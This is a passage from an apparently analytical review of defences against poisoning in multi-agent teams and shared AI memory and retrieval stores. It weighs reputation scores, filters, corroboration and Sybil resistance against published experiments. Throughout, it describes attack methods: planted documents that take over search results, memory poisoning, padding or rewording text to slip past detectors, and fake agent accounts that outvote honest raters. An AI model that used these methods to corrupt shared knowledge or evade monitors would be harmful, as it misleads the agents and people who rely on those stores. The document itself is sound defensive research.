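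Factual accuracy is the quality that matters most for data poisoning, and it was the hardest to assess. The classifier caught 91% of factual errors but also flagged 33% of messages that had none. In the main tests, the system therefore sent uncertain cases to another model that could search the web, so part of its success came from ordinary fact-checking.

He and colleagues tested the system on small teams with four kinds of attack. It caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, while a language model asked to rate the messages caught 50% to 68%. The system also flagged 7% to 10% of messages in teams that were not under attack and had answered correctly.

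In one test on physics questions, a team of four got 40% of questions wrong without an attack and 68% wrong when one agent had a corrupted role description. The filter reduced the error rate under attack to 48%, preventing about 70% of the extra errors. It also removed some useful messages, and across all the tests without an attack, error rates were 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points higher with the filter.

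The system also tracks each agent's record and removes any agent that it has flagged in more than 80% of messages over that agent's last 20 questions. In the tests, this removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. One attack rewrites messages so that the team refuses to do its task. On a set of general-knowledge questions, removing the compromised agent cut this attack's success rate from 90% to 2%.

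Those results all concern attackers that didn't try to evade the system. He and colleagues leave experiments on evasive attackers to future work, but they argue that an attacker can't refine its messages against the filter without access to it, and that an agent which behaves well at first will accumulate violations once it starts to lie.

Both arguments have gaps. Llama 3.1 8B is a public model, and the researchers released their code and data, so an attacker could build a similar filter and practise against it. The removal rule can also miss agents that lie only some of the time. An agent that lies on ten of every twenty questions would have about half its messages flagged, well short of the 80% needed for removal, so it would stay on the team. The message filter would still catch most of its lies, but the agent's record would add no protection.

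Zhang and colleagues more directly compared using past records with checking the current answer. Their MiniRep system adjusts an agent's reputation after a small verifier model checks the agent's new answer, and limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. They tested it with ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and recognising emotions in text. The alternatives they tested included plain majority voting, the Beta score, EigenTrust (which gives more weight to ratings from reputable members) and TrueSkill (which rates players by their results in games).

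| Task | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, under attack | MiniRep, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.3% (majority vote) | 66.8% | 54.4% (Beta) | 62.0% |
| Programming | 79.5% (majority vote) | 77.8% | 77.9% (EigenTrust) | 78.2% |
| Emotions, exact match | 21.5% (Beta) | 21.8% | 19.6% (Beta) | 21.2% |

With no attack, majority voting beat every conventional reputation score in mathematics and programming. Under attack, MiniRep's strongest rival on each task was a conventional reputation score. MiniRep led in mathematics by about 7.5 points with or without an attack, so most of that lead probably came from choosing better answers in general rather than from resisting attackers.

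Some of the attackers first built a good reputation and then began to lie. In eight such programming tests, MiniRep beat the best rival five times, tied twice and lost once. It won by one to three points, or one to three more working programs out of 100 tasks.

### What the tests have in common

In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the attackers' behaviour in advance. Most of this behaviour was simple, such as giving wrong answers whenever possible or defending one wrong answer in every round. The two studies that included an attacker with a plan found much smaller benefits from reputation, and scores frozen after the warm-up did serious harm.

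*DART* (2026) describes a reputation system for agents that records scores on a blockchain. It was tested with three adversaries, which corrupted 100%, 70% and 60% of their output. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knew how the scores worked could mix in enough good work to stay above the threshold for exclusion.

The teams were also small. The main experiments used four to ten agents, of which between an eighth and three-fifths were malicious. A malicious agent does a lot of damage in a team that size, but it is easy to observe because it answers the same questions as everyone else. In a shared store, there may be nothing to compare its notes with.

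Nearly all the questions came from standard tests with known answers. Researchers need these answers to measure whether a defence works, but some of the defences also used them. Abedini and colleagues used them to set trust, and Ebrahimi and colleagues used a judge that had a correct solution for each programming task. MiniRep and the methods competing with it instead learned from estimates of quality.

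Giving all hundred agents the same ten warm-up questions would be easy, but it would measure only how well they answer a quiz. A poisoner can answer all ten correctly and then write ten false notes about a library the quiz didn't cover.

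## Do reputation scores protect shared stores of knowledge?

A reputation system has less evidence for judging members of a shared store than members of a team, because a store's members seldom answer the same question. Errors also last longer. A bad answer in a team usually disappears when the session ends, but a bad note stays in the store after its author has gone and can mislead an agent months later.

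Many notes also have few readers, because search software tends to return a small number of documents for a disproportionate share of queries, an effect called hubness. A note that nobody uses produces no successes or failures, so it adds nothing to its author's record.

### How many planted documents are needed

Agents usually see only the top few search results, so an attacker has to outnumber the true notes on one question rather than in the whole store. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, measured this in a store of 100,000 documents. The software turned every document and query into a vector and returned the ten documents with vectors closest to the query's. Five planted documents took five of the ten places, and ten took nearly all of them. The number needed does not grow with the store, because a document competes only with others on the same subject.

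In a further test, ten planted documents in ordinary language gave an arbitrary code as the answer to a question. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, repeated the code for 88% of the questions, and never did so without the planted documents. All ten results supported the code, so the model had no conflicting evidence.

Attackers often need to plant fewer than ten passages. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) cites an attack called PoisonedRAG, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with five passages per question, and later attacks that need only one.

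Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, poisoned a chat assistant's memory, which held about 250 past exchanges for each of 120 questions. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a plausible wrong answer, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. Karunanidhi did not optimise their wording against the search software. These 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the memory, but they reduced the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 30%.

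A false entry ranked first for every question, although false entries made up only a fifth of the results. In a closely related test, the results also contained the true evidence for 99% of the questions, but accuracy was still only 32%. True evidence in the search results is therefore not enough to protect the reader.

By these measures, the hundredth agent could use its ten notes to fill all the results for one question, or to put three false notes into the results for each of three questions.

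### Cairn's simulated liars and slanderers

Chard and colleagues tested the Beta-based score used by Cairn, their rating platform, in a simulation of agents with six kinds of behaviour. Each agent chose another agent to do a task, learned whether the task succeeded, and submitted a rating. They averaged the results over 100 runs with different random numbers.

| Agent | Work | Ratings of others |
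|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always right | Truthful |
| Faulty | Right with a fixed probability | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | Lowest score for everyone |
| Colluder | Right only for its own group | Highest score for its group, lowest for others |
| Camouflaged | Right at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

The final scores of faulty agents differed from their true accuracy by an average of only 0.017. An agent that was right 70% of the time would typically have scored between 0.68 and 0.72. The formula did well, but the simulated raters always knew whether a task had succeeded. Agents using a real store often don't know, for example when a program silently ignores a setting that doesn't exist.

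While slanderers were a minority of raters, the system wrongly flagged almost no honest agents. As the slanderers' share approached half, it flagged nearly all of the honest agents. The change is probably this abrupt because all honest agents receive roughly the same mixture of ratings, so their averages fall below a cut-off of 0.5 at about the same time. If 40% of an honest agent's ratings are slander, its average rating is 0.6, and if 55% are, the average is 0.45.

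In a real store, dishonest raters need a majority only among those who have rated an item. Cairn's live database held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, an average of just over four each. Five dishonest ratings would outnumber the honest ones on a typical item, even if dishonest raters were rare across the platform.

The simulation's most useful result is that detection of bad agents varied with how agents used the scores to choose partners. Chard and colleagues measured detection with F1, which combines the share of bad agents that the system flags with the share of flagged agents that are bad, and equals 1 when both shares are 100%. When agents chose partners at random, F1 was 1.00. When they favoured partners in proportion to their scores, it was 0.94. When they used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, it fell to 0.07.

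The strict rule failed because it excluded liars before they had received enough bad ratings to be identified. With the simulation's settings, one bad rating lowers a new agent's score from 0.5 to 0.47. Under the strict rule, the agent then gets no more work and so no more ratings. Its one rating fades with time, so its score stays close to that of an untried agent.

An excluded agent cannot mislead anyone, so a low F1 does not mean that liars did more damage. But the network can no longer tell a liar from an honest agent whose first rating came from a slanderer, so it must exclude both or readmit both. As with newcomers, a store could avoid this by testing a few of an excluded source's notes itself.

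When agents chose partners by score, the system detected 95% of camouflaged agents within the simulated period and the rest when the simulation ran longer. A detected agent then got little work, but its bad record faded and other agents began to use it again. This gave it another chance to mislead someone before new failures exposed it and the cycle repeated.

Bad ratings can also be hard to find. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's live database with task descriptions and checked whether the first five results included the tool an agent had actually used. The search found it 72% of the time for most tools, but only 34% for tools with mostly negative ratings. Reports of failure resemble task descriptions less closely than reports of success do. An agent that searches for a tool and sees no complaints cannot conclude that the tool is safe.

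### Estimating reliability from the documents themselves

Cairn needs somebody to use a source and report what happened. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates reliability without such reports by comparing different sources' answers to the same questions.

Their system first groups documents by source and generates a set of factual questions. For each question, a language model writes one answer from each source's documents, or "I don't know" if the source has nothing relevant. As in Dawid and Skene's method, the system starts from a majority vote and repeatedly reweights the sources by how often they match the result. It ignores the questions on which a source had nothing to say, and gives each source the weight

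v = N × w − 1,

where N is the number of sources and w is the share of the source's answers that matched. With nine sources, one that matches 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, while one that matches 10% of the time gets −0.1, so its vote counts slightly against its answer.

When a user asks a new question, the system searches sources in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable, until it has found a set number with relevant documents. It then takes a weighted vote among those sources. Because it searches each source separately, one source cannot fill all the places in the results by contributing more documents, as it could in a system that only re-ranks search results.

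Hwang and colleagues tested the method with simulated sources built from three collections of questions. In one setting, each source was right either 10% or 90% of the time. The method did better than ordinary retrieval and an equally weighted vote when sources differed in reliability.

Reliability was easier to estimate under these conditions than it would be in a store of technical notes. The researchers used 200 questions, and each source had relevant documents for about 60% of them, so each estimate was based on about 120 answers. In the example of the hundred agents, each source has written only ten notes, few of which overlap with another source's. The method, like Dawid and Skene's, also fails if the first vote is mostly wrong.

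*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses links between documents instead. It deals with cyber threat intelligence, where analysts share reports about attackers and malicious websites. The method adapts PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports rarely cite each other, so a language model compares pairs of similar documents and scores, between 0 and 1, how far the newer one builds on the older one. That score is used as the strength of an inferred citation.

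Each document passes most of its score to the documents it cites, in proportion to the strength of the citations. The full method lowers the scores of old documents and adds a bonus for authors whose earlier documents scored well. To answer a question, the system finds twice as many documents as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores. It also tells the model that writes the answer to prefer high-scoring documents.

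Jia and colleagues tested AuthRank on a standard set of questions, with one to five poisoned documents per question. It raised accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The dataset doesn't include authors, so the gain came from links between documents, which makes it better evidence for automated corroboration than for reputation.

Another test used five queries about hacking groups in a collection of about 300 excerpts, with ten poisoned excerpts for each query. The system answered four correctly. For one group, a Wikipedia page that correctly linked it to Russia scored 0.92, while the best poisoned excerpt, which blamed China, scored 0.31. On the fifth query, the search returned only poisoned excerpts, and the system gave no answer because none scored well.

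In another example, an attacker published a blog post that described a website as harmless before using it in an attack. The ordinary system repeated the claim, while the system with AuthRank replied that it had no reliable information. This is an improvement, but the system would also disregard an honest analyst who was the first to report a dangerous website. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not measure how often it occurs. They also assume that attackers do not know about the score. An attacker who knew about it could plant a series of documents that seem to build on one another, so that each raises the scores of earlier ones.

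### Trust against relevance

A store that knows how far to trust each source still has to combine trust with relevance when it ranks results. Karunanidhi tested one common solution in Aegis, an open-source memory system from the company Quantify Labs, where Karunanidhi works. Aegis adds the two together:

ranking score = 0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust + smaller terms for age and other factors.

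An entry's trust score depends on how it arrived. Entries from the user's own conversations get 0.7, while those from web pages, tool output and other agents get 0. These scores are fixed and don't track past accuracy, but the arithmetic is the same for any trust score that a system adds to similarity.

If the other terms are equal, a trusted entry outranks an untrusted one only if the untrusted entry's lead in similarity is below 0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false entries used the same words as the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect on the attack. Karunanidhi then raised the weight of trust to 0.35 and lowered that of similarity to 0.45, which increased this limit to 0.54. The table shows the assistant's accuracy on the same 120 questions.

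| Contents of the memory | Trust ignored | Trust weight 0.15 | Trust weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three false, untrusted entries per question | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, with about a fifth of the true but irrelevant entries also untrusted | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No false entries, but the evidence for the right answers untrusted | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The higher weight works well in the second row partly because it also removes irrelevant entries that distracted the model. But in the third row, where the evidence for the right answers came through an untrusted channel, none of it reached the results for any of the 120 questions. The assistant usually said it did not know, which is safer than a false answer but makes the memory useless. Few real systems would receive all their evidence this way. Karunanidhi expects a proportional loss, so a store with a tenth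 of its evidence in untrusted entries would lose about a tenth of its answers.

A reputation score makes finer distinctions than these labels. Under Cairn's formula, an agent whose ten notes were all correct scores 0.82, a newcomer scores 0.50, and the hundredth agent scores 0.18 once all its notes have failed. At the lower trust weight, the hundredth agent's note would beat the good agent's if its similarity lead exceeded just 0.15 × 0.64 ÷ 0.60 = 0.16, so a false note with a lead of 0.32 would still win. At the higher weight, the lead would have to exceed 0.50, so the same note would lose.

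At that higher weight, a newcomer's note needs a lead of 0.25 to outrank the good agent's. An especially relevant note could therefore still reach readers, unlike the untrusted evidence in Karunanidhi's test. But a poisoner with no record could also reach them, because its lead of 0.32 exceeds 0.25.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many results may come from untrusted sources, instead of penalising each one. If these sources could fill only two of ten places, ten planted notes could take no more than two, and a true note from an unknown source would still have a chance of appearing. Copying the wording of the question would not get untrusted sources more places. Karunanidhi has not tested this design. The assistant made errors even when false entries filled only a fifth of its results, which suggests that a limit of two in ten would not be enough by itself.

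### Checks on the entry

An alternative to scoring sources is to inspect each entry before anyone reads it. Aegis screens all new entries for secrets, suspicious instructions and other warning signs. In its strongest configuration, the screen caught 83% of a set of hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences written to resemble attacks. It stopped none of the 360 false entries. A filter can't detect a wrong number in a sentence about a user's playlists unless it already has the right one.

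Other filters look for signs that an attacker wrote the text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RAGuard. It splits each retrieved document in two and measures how hard each half is for a language model to predict. It removes a document if the two measurements differ by an unusual amount, if either half is very hard to predict, or if the document is too similar to the query. RAGuard sets its cut-offs from a sample of documents in the store.

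Kumar and Sahaym suspected that such filters were detecting a quirk of the test data. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym built their own version of RAGuard and tested it on the original passages, then on the same passages with only the question deleted. Search still returned 93% of the edited passages, so the attack remained usable, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%.

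A filter can also keep most of its ability to rank documents and still make the wrong decisions. Kumar and Sahaym measured ranking by the chance that a filter scores a random planted document as more suspicious than a random clean one. They tested their own trained filter on medical documents after padding short planted passages to a normal length with shuffled words. The filter still ranked 95% of planted and clean pairs correctly, but at its fixed threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted passages, up from none before the padding. It had learned to score short documents as suspicious, so padding lowered the scores of nearly all the planted passages below the threshold.

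A threshold that flagged 5% of clean documents would have missed only 32% of poisoned ones. But in a version of the test with real sentences as padding, a practical attempt to repair the threshold using scores from separate clean documents reduced the misses only from 98% to 75%.

A reputation score with a fixed cut-off can fail in the same way. If slanderers supply 55% of the ratings in Cairn's simulation, honest agents average 0.45 and persistent liars average 0. The honest agents still rank well above the liars, but a cut-off of 0.5 excludes the honest agents too.

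One filter, TrustRAG, did not depend on the repeated question. It looks for groups of very similar passages, and its published code removed 98% of the PoisonedRAG passages even without the question, along with 12% of the clean ones. But its clustering stage missed 83% of the padded medical passages. These experiments used only 40 test questions for each collection of documents, and most of the filters were the researchers' own versions.

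Published tests of such defences often miss these weaknesses. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 tests and found that at least eight used planted text containing the target question, while five used text of unusual length or with repeated passages. Twelve did not report how many clean documents the defence would remove in normal use. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) observes that researchers have tested existing defences almost entirely on poison that looks statistically odd.

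Pathak and Sharma asked whether any check on admission could stop a coordinated group of documents. They began with a filter that compares each new document with 5,570 sample queries and rejects it if it would appear in the results for too many of them. This stops a single document designed to match many queries, but not ten documents that each match only one.

A check on the whole batch caught planted documents that were nearly identical. When the attacker made them more varied, an average of 4.5 out of ten got past the combined checks and into the results. The researchers then trained a classifier on thousands of batches, using all the measurements available from their checks. When set to flag 1% of legitimate uploads, it caught 4.2% of the attacks. It flagged genuine uploads on equally obscure subjects almost as often, at 3.8%.

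The underlying limit is simple. For any check that sees only the new documents and the sample queries,

share of attacks caught − share of genuine batches flagged ≤ D,

where D measures how different the two kinds of batch look, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If an attacker can make D close to zero, no choice of threshold will help. Ten false notes about a little-used library look much like ten true ones. The inequality is a mathematical fact, but the claim that attackers can bring D close to zero rests on the experiments, which covered two collections of documents and five ways of turning text into vectors.

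Agents' searches provide more evidence of whether documents were planted. A genuine set of notes on a new subject tends to appear in the results for many different queries, while the planted set appeared almost only for its target. Pathak and Sharma built a detector for recent documents that dominate the results for very few queries. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 genuine uploads, it caught all the attacks, again while flagging 1% of legitimate cases.

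This detector has weaknesses that matter for small technical subjects. An attacker could evade it by adding documents slowly, choosing a popular question or sending fake queries. An honest set of notes about a little-used library may also attract only one kind of query, and would then look like an attack. The genuine uploads in the test had plenty of demand, so the 1% rate may not apply to such notes.

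### Scoring the source or checking the entry

A source's track record adds information that the text does not contain, so Pathak and Sharma's limit does not apply to it. A system can treat two identical batches differently if one author's earlier notes failed when people tested them. But the record has to come from checks that can establish the truth, such as running the code. A score based on another reading of the text would reflect that reading's mistakes.

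Suppose the store tests two notes from each of the hundred agents, or 200 of its thousand notes, and the tests are reliable. Both of the tested notes from the hundredth agent fail. An honest agent, with an error rate of 2%, has only a 0.04% chance of failing both tests, so the chance that at least one of the 99 honest agents does so is about 4%. The store can then isolate all ten of the hundredth agent's notes, including the eight that nobody has tested.

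The same 200 tests would find only about four of the roughly twenty false notes by honest agents. The other sixteen or so would stay in the store, and source scores would not reveal them because they came from agents with good reputations. Source scores save work when errors are concentrated in a few sources, but finding errors spread among many honest sources requires checking individual entries. It makes sense to start with the notes that agents read most or that could do the most damage if followed.

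Combining the two kinds of evidence needs care. Kumar and Sahaym added a score for each source to their trained filter in an unusually easy setting, where the source's identity alone distinguished planted documents from clean ones. On the medical passages padded with shuffled words, the score made the ranking nearly perfect. But at its fixed threshold, the filter still missed 98.2% of the planted passages, down from 98.6%.

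In this system, a source's bad record could multiply the odds that a document was malicious by at most 20. If the text filter puts the odds at 1 to 100,000, the record can raise them only to 1 to 5,000, and the document still passes. This limit protects honest sources from an unfair record, but it also means that when the filter is confidently wrong about a text, even strong evidence against the source may not correct the error.

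A store can instead use agents' records to decide which entries to test. A note from an agent with two recent failures would go to a tester before any reader saw it, even if its text looked normal. The store would use the result to accept or reject the note and to update the agent's record, so an excluded agent would keep producing evidence about its reliability.

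## Can an attacker escape a bad record by using new identities?

An agent's record protects a store only while the agent keeps the same account. Once the hundredth agent's notes start to fail, its owner could abandon the account and open another, which researchers call whitewashing. The owner could also run many accounts at once that look like separate members, known as Sybil identities, and have them confirm each other's notes.

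### Discarding a bad record

On Cairn, the hundredth agent could raise its score from 0.18 to 0.50 by opening a new account instead of waiting for its bad ratings to fade. The failed notes stay attached to the old account, so the store can still isolate them, but the owner can reword the notes and submit them again.

If accounts are free, a sensible attacker will abandon any account that scores below a newcomer's. A network can therefore penalise a source only by the gap between its current score and the starting score. This gap can be valuable to an established source. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) cites a field experiment in which a reputable eBay seller earned 8.1% more under its established name than under new ones. To increase the penalty, a network has to treat newcomers worse, and *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and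 Resnick, 2001) works out how much a community loses by doing so.

In this model, members pair up at random in every round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A member who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points and the victim loses 1, while two cheaters get nothing. Everyone can see what each account has done before. After every round, newcomers replace a share α of the members.

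When members cannot change their names, they can all cooperate all the time, because a cheater faces punishment in the next round. When new names are free, the cheater comes back as a newcomer and avoids it. The community can still deter cheating if established members often cheat newcomers, who have to accept this as their dues. The dues need to be just high enough that starting again costs as much as cheating gains. The share of the possible benefit that the community loses is then

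α ÷ (2 − α).

If a tenth of the members leave after each round, so that a member stays ten rounds on average, the loss is 0.1 ÷ 1.9, or about 5%. It falls mainly on newcomers. By the model's formulas, established members have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings with them, and an honest newcomer earns roughly nothing in its first round instead of 1 point. It later recovers about half of what it lost by cheating later newcomers.

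Charging newcomers dues only after a round in which somebody cheated would spare few of them in a large community, because somebody nearly always cheats, makes a mistake or enjoys causing trouble. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large community with occasional errors, no equilibrium produces substantially more cooperation than charging all newcomers.

They also describe a real case in which a girl who said she was 15 spent months deceiving an online support group of about 400 members, most of them parents of premature babies. Afterwards, a coordinator began checking that members really were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

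In a shared store, dues would probably mean ranking newcomers' notes low in search results. This would also hurt readers, since a newcomer may have written the only good note on a subject. A more useful form of dues would be to have newcomers test existing notes, including some whose results are already known. Either form deters only members who want to stay and benefit for a long time. A poisoner who wants to do damage once has no future benefits to lose, so dues would only delay the attack and make it take more work.

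### Sixty accounts against forty

Suppose 40 honest agents test the same ten notes and report their results correctly, while an attacker runs 60 accounts that always report the opposite. The attacker wins every vote by 60 to 40. With a Beta score, each false note gets 61 ÷ 102, or 0.60, and each true note gets 0.40.

Scoring raters by their agreement with the majority makes matters worse. Each fake account matches the majority on all ten notes and scores 11 ÷ 12, or 0.92. Each honest agent matches it on none and scores 0.08. Log-odds voting then gives a fake account a weight of 2.4 and an honest agent a weight of −2.4, so every honest verdict counts as evidence for the attacker's side.

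Forty-one accounts would have been enough to outvote the 40 honest ratings, and far fewer would be enough for an item with only a few honest ratings. If the network knew that one party ran all 60 accounts, it could count them as a single vote, and the attacker would lose by 40 to 1.

### Why separate identities are hard to prove

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers a computer that knows the other members of a network only through their messages. To check whether two accounts belong to different parties, the computer can ask a trusted authority, test the accounts itself or rely on what other members say. Without a trusted authority, the other two methods fail except under unrealistic conditions.

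A test can show that two accounts belong to different parties only if it requires something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time needed for one. The puzzles must be easy enough for the honest member with the least computing power, so an attacker with 50 times that power can pass as 50 members. The network also has to test all accounts at the same time. Otherwise one computer can solve the puzzles for any number of accounts, one after another.

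Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a network accepts any account that ten existing members vouch for, an attacker with ten accepted accounts can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with no more computing power than the weakest member can get several accounts accepted if members test accounts at different times. With 99 honest members, the attacker could divide them into nine groups of eleven and present a different account to each group in turn. Each account would get eleven vouchers, so the network would accept all nine.

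A network without a central authority can rule out these attacks only if all members have nearly equal resources, they test every account at once, and each account must be vouched for by more members than there are faulty ones. Douceur argues that no large network can meet these conditions. Rented computing has probably made equal resources even less realistic, since an attacker can rent many machines just for the test.

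Some networks implicitly depend on an authority. For instance, a network that allows one account per internet address relies on the bodies that allocate addresses, and a change in how they allocate them can weaken the protection. The argument does not apply to a company knowledge store that admits only the company's own agents, because the company is the authority.

### Scores that depend only on the pattern of ratings

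A network might accept that some accounts are fake and try to calculate scores so that those accounts don't help an attacker. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities, apart from trivial ones that give every account the same score. A reputation function calculates scores from a trust graph, which has a point for each account and an arrow from each rater to every account it has rated. The function is symmetric if renaming the accounts would leave the scores in the same places on the graph, which means that no account gets special treatment.

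Tang sketches the proof with four accounts. Suppose account 4 has the highest score and the attacker owns account 1. The attacker creates copies of accounts 2, 3 and 4, and links them to each other and to account 1 in the same pattern as the originals. The two halves of the graph are now mirror images, so account 4 and its copy must have the same score. The attacker gains either way, because either account 1 now has the same score as account 4, or the attacker owns a copy that ranks above account 1.

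An attacker does not always need so many copies. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a stronger version of the theorem in which the attacker may add only one account. However, the theorem does not measure how much an attacker gains, and a network might tolerate a small gain. It also applies only to scores based on members' ratings of one another. If the store itself runs the advice in a note and the advice fails, 60 approvals from fake accounts make no difference.

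A network can avoid the theorem by giving up symmetry and measuring trust from a chosen starting point. The simplest such score depends on the number of steps along the arrows from a trusted account. If no honest member has rated the attacker's fake accounts, every path to them passes through the attacker's original account, so they are further away than the original and cannot improve its rank.

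A score based on maximum flow treats each rating as a pipe with limited capacity and measures how much trust can flow from the starting point to each account. Fake accounts cannot widen the pipes that lead to the attacker, so they cannot raise the attacker's score. But Loiseau notes that the attacker may still rise in the ranking if other accounts' scores fall. Each fake account can also score as highly as the original when the network measures it separately. If the network then gave each one a full vote, it would still lose to the 60 accounts, so it has to limit the total trust that flows to them.

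Replacing the formula with a language model does not remove the problem. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on trust graphs. The best combinations of model and prompt correctly answered over 97% of questions about basic properties of trust, such as whether it passes along a chain. The models also predicted trust in real networks better than older methods when few labelled examples were available. They were still vulnerable to attackers who altered the graph, although an added defence recovered up to 29% of performance.

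Many existing systems protect themselves by keeping their algorithms secret, avoiding high-stakes uses or identifying malicious users from outside information, according to *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016). Christiano proposes a system with a proven guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions, so protection need not depend on secrecy.

### EigenTrust with and without trusted members

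Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a score for file-sharing networks in which some members passed off worthless files as real ones. Each member divides its trust among the members that have given it good files. The network then repeatedly recalculates every member's score:

new score = (1 − a) × trust received + a × p.

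The trust a member receives is the sum of the trust other members give it, weighted by each giver's own score. The value p is a fixed share of trust that the designers assign in advance to a few members, often called seeds. The value a sets how much these seeds matter.

Suppose A and B are honest, while X and Y belong to an attacker. A gives all its trust to B. B gives 90% of its trust to A and 10% to X, which once gave B a good file. X and Y trust only each other. The table shows the scores with no seeds (a = 0) and with one seed (a = 0.2).

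| Version | A | B | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, no seeds | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| No seeds, after 10 rounds | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| No seeds, after 50 rounds | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| A is the seed, final scores | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| X is the seed, final scores | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Without seeds, a tenth of B's trust passes to X in each round and none comes back, so the attacker eventually holds almost all the trust. With A as the seed, a fifth of all trust returns to A in each round, and the attacker's total settles at 0.15. That total would be the same with 60 fake accounts that trusted only one another, because it depends on how much trust B gives away. If B gave X half its trust, the attacker would hold 0.47. If the designers mistakenly chose X as the only seed, the attacker would hold all the trust.

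In EigenTrust, new members start with a score of zero, the lowest possible, so an attacker gains nothing by discarding a bad record. To let honest newcomers build a reputation, the system has a 10% chance of choosing a member with a score of zero for a download. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 60 ordinary honest members and three trusted ones, then added malicious members until they made up as much as 70% of the network. Bad files stayed at around 10% of all downloads, compared with the 5% or so that honest mistakes alone would have caused.

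The simulation assumed that the network calculated the scores correctly. In the full design, members calculate each other's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a coordinated group with more than 40% of the accounts could change the results. Kamvar and colleagues consider a group that large unlikely unless one attacker creates thousands of accounts. To prevent that, they rely on new accounts taking effort or money to create.

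### Raising the price of an account

Verified identity is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil identities completely. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, and the authority has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. An attacker with stolen documents or willing helpers can still get several accounts, and a government could issue as many genuine documents as it wanted. The checks also exclude people without papers and deter those who need to stay anonymous.

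Friedman and Resnick suggest keeping most of that anonymity by having an intermediary certify one lasting pseudonym per person in each community without learning the pseudonym. They compare this to a sealed envelope that contains the new name and a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks that the applicant has not applied before and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the paper inside. Cryptographic signatures can do the same digitally. A member with a bad record then cannot return under a second certified name without borrowing somebody else's identity.

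An entry fee needs no identity check, and it lets a community trust newcomers from the start. However, the same fee is a greater burden on poor members than on rich ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to rich members than to poor ones. A fee large enough to cancel the 1 point a rich cheater gains would take 100 points from a poor member, who can expect to earn only about 10 during their whole stay. If a shared store charged $5 per account, 60 accounts would cost $300. A company promoting its product could easily afford that, but the $5 fee might stop a student from correcting a single note.

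Staking requires each source to leave a deposit, which it loses if it misbehaves. Honest sources get their money back, so a deposit can be larger than a fee, though it still excludes anyone who cannot spare the cash. Someone also has to decide what counts as misbehaviour. If an honest source is wrong in 2% of its notes and loses its deposit after one false note, it has an 18% chance of losing the deposit within ten notes. If it loses the deposit only after two false notes, the chance falls to 1.6%, but a poisoner can then submit one false note from each account and lose nothing.

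*On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) proves a related limit for blockchain networks whose members take on extra duties backed by staked deposits. An attacker can keep some of its accounts out of an attack or attack with several of them, and no rule for confiscating deposits prevents both strategies. Networks with uniformly random connections remained Sybil-proof in the paper's analysis, but this protection was sensitive to even small differences between two groups of members. A shared store would also have to prove that a note was false before it could confiscate a deposit.

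Limits on new accounts burden honest members less, but a separate limit for each account does little, because 60 accounts that may each submit one note a day can submit 60 between them. A joint limit on all newcomers works better, such as Karunanidhi's cap on untrusted search results. An attacker who opens more accounts then can't get more places than the cap allows, but can still crowd out honest newcomers. If five honest newcomers compete with 60 fake accounts for a single place and the store chooses at random, an honest one gets it in only one of every 13 searches on average. An attacker can also open accounts months in advance and wait until they no longer count as new.

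### Agents that can be copied

Human attackers need time to operate 60 convincing accounts, but the owner of an AI agent can start 60 copies with very little effort, and each copy can write in a different style. Traupman mentions CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep software out, as one way to stop automated registration on sites for people. A network of agents cannot use them because its honest members are software too.

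Copying an agent makes it unclear whose accuracy its record describes. If an owner turns an agent with a score of 0.96 into 60 agents and each inherits the score, the owner gets 60 trusted votes from one good record. If the copies start as newcomers instead, honest owners lose a record that may still predict the copies' accuracy very well. An owner can also replace the model behind an account, so that the old results describe a model the account no longer uses.

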